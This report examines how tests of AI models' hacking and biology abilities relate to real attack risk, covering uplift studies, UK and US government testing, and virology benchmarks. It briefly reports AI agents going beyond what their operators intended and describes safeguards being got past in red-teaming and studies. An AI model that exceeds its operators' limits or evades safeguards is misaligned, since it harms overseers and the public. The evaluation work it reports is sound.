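# Measuring the gap between AI capability and operational use in cybersecurity and biosecurity

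## What is the difference between AI capability and operational capability?

Before releasing a new AI model, developers and government institutes often test whether it could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. They can't carry out a real attack as a test, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, hacking puzzles, simulated networks and harmless laboratory work. A model can do very well on all of these and still be of little use to an attacker, while a model with a middling score can supply the one thing a competent attacker lacked.

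Capability is what a model can do under stated test conditions. Operational capability is the ability to complete a whole real-world task, given the obstacles, resources and opponents involved. Tests mostly measure capability, but harm depends on operational capability, and researchers don't understand well how one translates into the other. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says the main gap in what researchers know about AI and biological weapons is how to translate demonstrated capabilities into estimates of risk. It also notes that most cyber evaluations test isolated skills rather than a full attack.

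### Four things a test can measure

Knowledge is the easiest to test. A model answers questions about, for example, network protocols or why a laboratory procedure failed, and a grader compares the answers with a key. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) separates these question-and-answer tests from practical exploitation tasks, in which the model must break into a system.

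Those practical tasks measure what a model can do on an isolated job. The usual format in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden piece of data. The puzzle's designer has already picked the target and made sure it has a weakness, and the task ends once the model retrieves the data.

Completing a task from start to finish is harder, because the model must find its own route through many steps and remember what it has already done. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks to test this ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), on an Anthropic model, explains that even the hardest puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks.

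Finally, a test can measure what a person achieves with the model's help. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than comparable people do without it. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to a group with AI or a group without it. The group without AI normally keeps ordinary internet access, since an attacker would have that anyway. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as only the gain over public tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so the comparison group may get some AI help too.

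The word "uplift" is confusing because organisations use it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while AISI uses it for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. The paper reports that OpenAI uses the term rarely, and then to mean the difference between one model version and the next, a comparison that involves no human.

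Scores on the four measures can differ in either direction. A beginner who does not know what to ask may get nothing from a model that can give the right answer. A model that always fails at the same step may still be adequate for a user who can do that step unaided, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues think some cyber benchmarks understate the risk.

All of these measurements are affected by elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Elicitation can be as simple as raising the token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt, so a low score may reflect a small budget. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

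Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks that limit harmful use of a released model. Tests with the safeguards on measure what a customer can get the model to do, which may be less than what it can do with them off. This distinction matters much less for an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes, because anyone can run a modified copy without the safeguards.

### Why success on the parts need not mean success on the whole

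Take a task with 32 steps, the number in AISI's simulated corporate network. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, every step is necessary, and the outcome of one step has no bearing on the next. The chance of completing the whole is 0.95 multiplied by itself 32 times:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

So a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes the whole task about one time in five. Small improvements at each step greatly increase that rate. At 99% per step, the model finishes about 72% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of only four points, and an observer might reasonably conclude that little had changed.

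Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call this formula only a baseline, because real agents can recover from errors and because real steps depend on each other. (An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps.)

Recovering from failed steps can greatly raise the success rate. If the model can try each step twice, and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, both tries fail only 0.25% of the time. The whole task then succeeds about 92% of the time. This assumes that the model notices the failure, that the failure did no damage, and that the same cause won't make the second try fail. Wang and colleagues cite data on one coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that drop may occur because hard tasks make both the first failure and the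 second more likely.

AI agents also have trouble noticing errors. The same researchers had a language model annotate the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents recover, but it suggests that they could have avoided many of the failures with information they already had.

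Dependence between steps can raise or lower the overall success rate. With a 95% success rate at every step, the whole task succeeds 95% of the time if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, perhaps because the model cannot handle one type of network, but it never succeeds if the failures are spread so that every run has at least one.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether models complete chains of tasks more or less often than independent steps would imply. It tested 19 models on routine software jobs, singly and in chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs. If success at each step were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-job chains, but it passed 72.7%. One explanation is that success is correlated across steps, so a model that does well early in a chain tends to do well later. The other is that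 the graders checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, so an agent could pass without getting every intermediate job right. The study does not show how much each contributed, but the true benefit from correlation is probably smaller than the difference between 35% and 72.7%.

The same benchmark measures both whether a model can do a task and whether it does so every time. Given five attempts at each task, each model passed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, and between 42% and 86% all five times. The first measure is more relevant when an attacker can retry without penalty, and the second when the attacker has a single chance.

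For now, the only dependable way to find out whether a model can complete a long task is to have it try, because how to extrapolate from short tasks is still disputed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's later conclusion that the failure rate instead falls as a task goes on, but disputes that reading. Runs on hard tasks fail early, so the runs that remain are mostly on easy tasks, and the average failure rate would appear to fall even if it were constant within every task.

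### What a real operation adds

Tests supply many things that a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants in a laboratory study are given the equipment and materials. A model in a simulated attack often starts with access to the network, as Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's test. A real attacker must obtain regulated materials or break into the network, pay for the work, and continue until it is finished, all without drawing attention. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think these material obstacles and the difficulty of the procedures are still significant barriers for novices who want to build weapons.

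Researchers argue most about the obstacle of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) divides this knowledge by how much an AI assistant might help. An assistant probably can't teach muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette. It could perhaps convey undocumented tweaks to a procedure and knowledge scattered across several specialities, since an expert could put both into words. Sandbrink's historical example is Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo whose attempts at biological weapons failed. Sandbrink suggests that Endo might have succeeded with tailored instructions and help in troubleshooting.

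Operational capability also depends on how well a model can act against active defenders. AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks had none and that the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger a security alert, so it would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The risk of detection also makes retrying less useful, because each attempt exposes the model again. Even a model that never makes a mistake would get through unnoticed only about 52% of the time if it had a 2% chance of detection at each of 32 steps.

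However, an attacker's chances can be better in practice than in the test, because a criminal who fails against one company can move on to another. An attacker with a 19% chance against each of five separate networks has about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate that is too low to be useful against one particular company can therefore be enough for someone willing to rob any company.

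### Why cyber and biology need different tests

A cyberattack consists of software acting on software. Testers can build a copy of a company's network, let a model attack it from start to finish, then reset everything and run the test again the same afternoon. Because the model doesn't need a person to carry out any of the steps, cyber tests can measure what it achieves alone, although testers struggle to reproduce the company's defence.

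Biology requires physical work, and automated laboratories are beginning to take over some of it. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI still helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier. Testers also cannot let volunteers attempt dangerous biological tasks, because such a study would be hazardous and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, could violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

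Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They use "real uplift" only for gains in what people can do at the bench, not in what they can describe, and they think skill is often the bigger barrier for an untrained person. The difference showed in an earlier version of their set-up, when the AI system kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

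A proxy is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real task, and that depends on the threat model, meaning the assumed attacker, means and aim. For example, a procedure that requires expensive equipment provides little evidence about a lone amateur who could not afford it. Laboratory studies can also take months to plan and run, and by then a newer version of the tested model may be available.

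### Why one uplift figure cannot cover every user

Uplift is the difference AI makes to a person's results, so it depends on how well they would have done without it. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 5% and an expert's from 60% to 70%. The beginner's chance grows fivefold and the expert's by a sixth, but the expert gains 10 percentage points to the beginner's 4 and is far more likely to succeed. Which increase matters more depends on how many beginners and experts want to try.

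Chan and colleagues work through the main types of user for biology:

- A novice, with little or no training in the field, gains information and help with troubleshooting, and still has to do the physical work.
- A trained individual can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers, so even basic university training may increase the benefit.
- An organised group can pool skills and equipment, which lets it turn advice into action more easily than one person can.
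- A state may gain less in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but a modest improvement on top of specialist staff and advanced facilities could have larger consequences.

Insiders cut across these types. Someone with legitimate access to a laboratory can get around checks that would stop an outsider.

Studies also define "novice" differently, so a result from one group of novices may not hold for another. For biology, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree in the field. The Los Alamos pilot recruited laboratory employees who had never done this kind of bench work.

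In cybersecurity, the benefit also varies with the stage of the attack. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its expectations for the following two years in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. Its scale, from lowest to highest, is minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Stage of the attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, their suppliers, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
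|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malicious software | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

These are analysts' judgements about models that are now long out of date, so the individual entries should carry little weight. The differences between them are more useful. The least skilled attackers had the most to gain from help with deception and nothing to gain in moving through a network, and an average over the column would hide both facts. In a later forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), NCSC still expected only the most capable states to realise AI's full potential in advanced operations in the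 near term.

Many evaluators do not specify which type of attacker their tests represent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends that testers define the attacker before they begin, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Readers could then see that a finding of "no uplift" applies to untrained volunteers with a few days to spare, not to a funded team with a year.

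## Who runs these tests, and what do they publish?

The UK and US governments each have a body that tests advanced AI models, but neither body can force a company to hand over a model. The British body, AISI, still publishes many of its results. Its American counterpart stopped publishing in 2026, and the US government has since added a set of hacking tests whose design is secret.

### The UK AI Security Institute

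The UK government set up AISI in November 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 systems and collected the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its methods include question sets, hacking puzzles, simulated networks, and studies of what people achieve with AI. It also employs experts to try to get past companies' safeguards.

The report gives combined results. Many of its charts show the best score any model had reached by each date, because AISI wanted to show trends rather than rank models or developers. The report includes some of the information readers need to judge the scores. For example, AISI used more than 280 questions in each of its chemistry and biology sets, compared the models with scientists with PhDs, and normally ran each task ten times per model. But it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and leaves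 out the results of some methods it used. AISI also publishes reports on individual models, such as the one on Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI works with NCSC, the government's technical authority on cyber security. NCSC tracks real attackers, and AISI measures what models can do. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that the two were studying how to respond to incidents that involve AI agents. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website lists other partners, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It also describes an AISI team that works with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

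### How the testers get access to models

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on their goodwill. Companies benefit from sharing because AISI's testing can find vulnerabilities before release, when a developer can still fix them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has found dozens this way.

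AISI relied on developers' goodwill for access to new models because British law gave it no power to require access, and in the autumn of 2026 that access was in doubt for more than two weeks. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models.

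The US body, best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works through voluntary agreements, which it has had with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the first two, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements let government evaluators test models in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026).

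Open-weight models are the exception, because testers can download them without asking anyone. CAISI could therefore evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without an agreement. But unless the developer shares the model early, testing starts after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

Developers may also switch safeguards off for these tests. When a model refuses a request, testers learn that the refusal worked but not what the model could have done. They need to know both because safeguards can fail. AISI found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested by the time of its trends report. The expert effort needed to get past the safeguards for some kinds of malicious request differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

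If testers had only the public version, they might spend most of their time trying to get past refusals, and a low score could mean either a weak model or a strong filter. But a version without safeguards is the most dangerous to share, so a developer will probably give it only to testers it trusts. This makes good relations with developers even more important.

### What remains voluntary in the UK

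*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report on AI safety by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised AISI's work but noted that it is not a regulator. AISI therefore has no power to delay a release, even when a test result is clear and alarming. The committee also said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

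Disclosure of incidents has depended on the same goodwill. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, described cases from the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported these cases. The UK imposes no general duty to report such events, but the committee wants it to.

Ministers once planned to put some of this into law. In reply to an earlier parliamentary committee, the government promised to consult on binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models and to give AISI a statutory basis, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The frontier AI bill has not arrived, and Jones (2026), in *King’s Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, noted that the King's Speech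 of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, did not include a standalone AI bill. In September the government also declined to back MP Alex Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligent AI, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

One such measure may come through a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for which the government proposed a new clause in October. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The Cabinet Office described its plans more mildly, saying it was exploring changes to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks.

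If Parliament passes a clause as broad as Smith describes, the government could demand access to models instead of asking for it. Enforcement would still be difficult, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The committee's November report still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as a gap.

### The American centre and its silence

The US Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

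By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop confirms the new name in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) and places the centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The centre published its evaluations of DeepSeek under the older name, CAISI.

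CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). The director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. As of November, the head of NIST was also running the centre.

By then CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The Wall Street Journal first reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* said the pause would last while agencies carried out a new executive order. In November the Associated Press reported as fact that publication had stopped, and added that in August Congress had begun asking why. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.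 The halt is therefore well established, but the evidence that officials ordered it comes from anonymous sources.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in June. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and cited CAISI's work on DeepSeek, which compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security weaknesses. Businesses could use those findings to decide which models to avoid.

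Meanwhile, the White House has drawn closer to the centre. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more prominence and money. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders have little chance of finding out who is right.

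### The classified hacking tests

The executive order behind the reported pause is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the defence department's National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, but the order does not mention CAISI.

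The order sets out a procedure that companies can choose to follow:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's cyber capabilities with a threshold.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
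4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they have no duty to tell the public anything. The order also says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the arrangement voluntary in form but pointed to the substantial machinery behind it, including the NSA's benchmark and the review period before release. The testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities, not biological risk.

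The administration finalized the tests in early August. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official gave no immediate details of the measures the government would use or how it would report the results. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that companies are invited to take part and can decline. CBS News (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not released the framework.

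The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November the administration declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The public therefore has no official account of which tasks the benchmark contains, how testers score them, or what score makes a model "covered".

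### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. AISI withholds detailed descriptions of high-risk tasks because they could show an attacker what to try. Publishing test questions can also make a test less reliable, because developers may train new models on them, perhaps by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability.

Classified tests might also draw on what intelligence agencies know about weaknesses in real systems, which the agencies could hardly publish. Companies have trade secrets to protect, too. The executive order allows for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, without which some developers might refuse to take part.

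These arguments are strongest for the test questions themselves. A recent chemistry test, DualChem, shows how much testers can publish while holding the questions back. The company Scale AI built it with CAISI and announced it in October 2026. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale kept the data out of circulation. It still disclosed that the test has 600 questions, that it had tried about 30 models, and that they were typically right about half the time, with the best at about 67%. (Scale describes the test as a way to study uplift, but it measures only capability.)

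Secrecy about methods is harder to defend, because publishing test settings would give attackers little help and readers need them to interpret the results. Suppose one agency reports that a model failed a simulated attack and another reports that one succeeded. The models might differ, or the difference could come from the token budget, the number of attempts, the safeguards, or whether anyone was defending the network. A reader who doesn't know these settings can't tell which explanation is right or judge whether the test resembled a real attack.

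Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question. If the NSA published it, outsiders could ask whether it was sensible and whether officials applied it consistently. But a developer could then avoid the designation by training or testing its model to score just below the threshold.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. No qualified outsider checks either decision, so an error in the benchmark could persist through every assessment that relies on it.

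### Proposals for evidence that others can check

As a remedy, the Federation wants a second set of experts with security clearance to assess the standards. It proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified work and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation admits the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order gives none.

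This would let a second team catch errors without exposing the test, but it would not let the public compare results. The assessors would be independent of the AI companies but not of the defence department that sponsors them.

UK proposals go further towards compulsory testing. The Commons committee identified ten gaps in the country's framework, including that companies' safety claims are not independently verified and that companies are not required to provide safety evidence before release. An independent research group has called for a regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for a model's release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*. Compulsory access would make it harder for companies to choose which models AISI sees, but AISI's findings would be no easier to check unless the law also required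 it to publish its methods.

The UK government has promised to support AI verification, the developing field of checking claims about how developers built and tested their systems. As of October 2026, the government had not yet announced the details.

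## What do written and computer-based biology tests show?

Most tests of AI models' biological abilities need no laboratory. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines the biological tests published by eight AI companies. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Once specialists have written such questions, testers can cheaply run them on every new model.

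Some questions test knowledge of biology and laboratory methods. Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with a photograph, and ask for the cause or the next step. For a graded written plan, the model writes full instructions for a laboratory procedure, and another model marks them against a specialist's list of requirements. In agent tasks, the model uses software tools to make a finished product, such as a working program. Testers usually give the same problems to human specialists, because a score of 45% is hard to interpret without a comparison.

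### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is one of the most widely used troubleshooting tests. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team built it. Sixty-eight virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and other specialists reviewed them without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped every question that non-specialists could answer by searching the web, which left 322, about two thirds with an image. It also left out material it judged too hazardous.

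To get a human score, SecureBio gave each virologist questions in the specialities they had named. The virologists averaged 22.1%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The scores look low partly because the marking is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used the same test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and explain that the test-taker must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Suppose a question has five statements, and success on one has no bearing on the others. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), while someone who does so 85% of the time gets it right about 44% of the time. So o3 could have doubled the virologists' score with a lead of only 11 percentage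 points on individual statements.

The comparison also depends on the answer key, which records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual specialists were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. In a real laboratory, a virologist who is stuck asks colleagues, which the test did not allow. The result therefore shows that o3 gave better answers than most virologists working alone, but not that it would beat a good research group.

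Models have since outscored all the virologists. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off. It scored 52.0%, higher than any virologist who had taken the test or any model SecureBio had tried. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored all the virologists. Models released since April may well score higher, but comparisons with them need care because the test has changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a version with 279 questions and gives results only for those without images.

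GPT-5.5 also did better than nearly every specialist on SecureBio's other question sets. One covers the human pathogens that specialists consider most open to misuse. Another, World Class Biology, tests knowledge that only a few people have. GPT-5.5 scored 53% on it, compared with under 15% for specialists, according to a SecureBio post, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*.

### What AISI found

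AISI got similar results with its own questions, which ask for written answers. Its trends report shows that models outscored specialists with biology PhDs in early 2024 and those with chemistry PhDs later that year. By late 2025 the best models scored 60% higher than the biology specialists in relative terms, which works out to about 61% against the specialists' 38%. On troubleshooting, the best models scored almost 90% higher than specialists, which works out to roughly 83% against 44%.

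Models took longer to catch up with specialists on questions with photographs, such as a picture of bacterial colonies in a dish. They first beat specialists in mid-2025, on two of the three task types AISI used. Models showed a clearer weakness on agent tasks. They could find the genetic sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to complete a DNA design from start to finish, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

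AISI also had models write full laboratory plans and scored them out of ten. A plan scoring below five lacks at least one essential component and would fail as written. Models first wrote feasible plans in late 2024.

The best-known novice result in the trends report also concerns written plans. AISI asked non-experts to write a plan for a virology procedure, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This "roughly fivefold" figure measures the quality of the written plans, not whether the people who wrote them could carry them out.

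Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds 4.7 times as high mean that people with AI were less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, the AI group's rate would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high. If 5% had, the AI group's rate would be about 20%, or four times as high.

The trends report mentions laboratory work separately. AISI arranged for selected plans to be tried in a laboratory to check that the scoring was sound. The report also says that in internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures and no comparison with novices who had no AI. The link between heavier use and success could also arise because more persistent people both asked more questions and did better work.

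News coverage did not clearly separate these findings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made a non-expert almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan, and added that AISI had "tested the capability in a real-world wet lab". A reader could easily conclude that novices had carried out the procedure in a lab.

Whether a plan counts as "feasible" depends on how it is marked, and plans are harder to mark than multiple-choice questions. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes an early version of AISI's method, in which a model marked each plan ten times and AISI took the median score. On a harmless exercise in plant genetics, human experts rechecked a small sample of the plans that the automatic marker had passed. They lowered the scores of more than 70% of them, usually because the plan did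 not name a component that the marking scheme required. The experts were applying the scheme, not judging whether the plans would work, so the automatic marker was clearly too lenient, but it is less clear how many of those plans would have failed. AISI has continued to revise the method since then.

### Novices with AI against novices with the internet

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, ran the most detailed public study of novices on computer-based tasks. They compared people who could use AI models with people who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks. The AI group could switch between leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

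In the study, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the six question-based sets over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. A separate group of 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, took the two sets of longer tasks. Each was randomly assigned to work with or without AI, usually on a single task.

Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's summary calls this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is again a ratio of odds (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The effect differed widely between tasks:

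| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A DNA design task that needs programming | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The long virology task was the only set on which AI did not help. Everyone who took it received the key scientific paper instead of having to find it, which may have removed most of AI's advantage. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence either way.

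Four of the eight sets had scores from specialists, who used the internet but not AI. Novices with AI beat them on three of those four. The specialists scored 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen questions, both below the novices with AI. In molecular biology, the specialists outscored the novices, 32.5% to 25.3%. The specialists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time.

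The models often did better alone than with a novice. In molecular biology they scored 49.2% alone, almost twice the score of novices using them. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and the researchers suggest that participants should have trusted the models more on many questions. The clearest exception was a set of very hard general exam questions, where novices with AI beat every model, but a few participants had found some of those questions in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

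The novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. A confident mistake loses one mark on a written test, but it could ruin the rest of a long procedure, and a novice might not find out until much later.

Zhang and colleagues infer that AI safeguards hardly hinder misuse, which goes further than their evidence supports. They found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, but that figure comes from a language model's reading of what participants wrote, and some may not have mentioned a refusal. The virology test also leaves out the most hazardous material, so it provides little evidence of how the same models would respond to an openly dangerous request.

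The overall effect is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The results on six of the eight sets came from only ten people. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, so they may have used them better than most beginners would. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The researchers could not rule out that some people in the internet group secretly used AI, though that would have made the measured benefit smaller.

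### Agents against biologists

In agent tests, the model does the work itself instead of helping a novice. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that combine molecular biology with programming, including one in which the model writes code for a laboratory robot. Between 9 and 13 biologists with PhDs or equivalent experience completed each task, with a limit of five hours per task.

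The biologists averaged between 20% and 33% on the three tasks. The models averaged between 39% and 100%, and each beat the median biologist on every task it did not refuse. The averages exclude refusals, so they overstate how much help a customer would have got from four of the models. Three refused one task completely, and the fourth refused it more than 90% of the time. Models did best where published instructions exist and worst on the task that required a new idea.

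The researchers also tested the robot task in a laboratory. An OpenAI model wrote the code, and a human assistant set up the robot and passed error messages back to the model. The robot correctly assembled DNA from a commercial kit in all three attempts. This is good evidence that the computer score carried over to real equipment for one routine step with a person helping.

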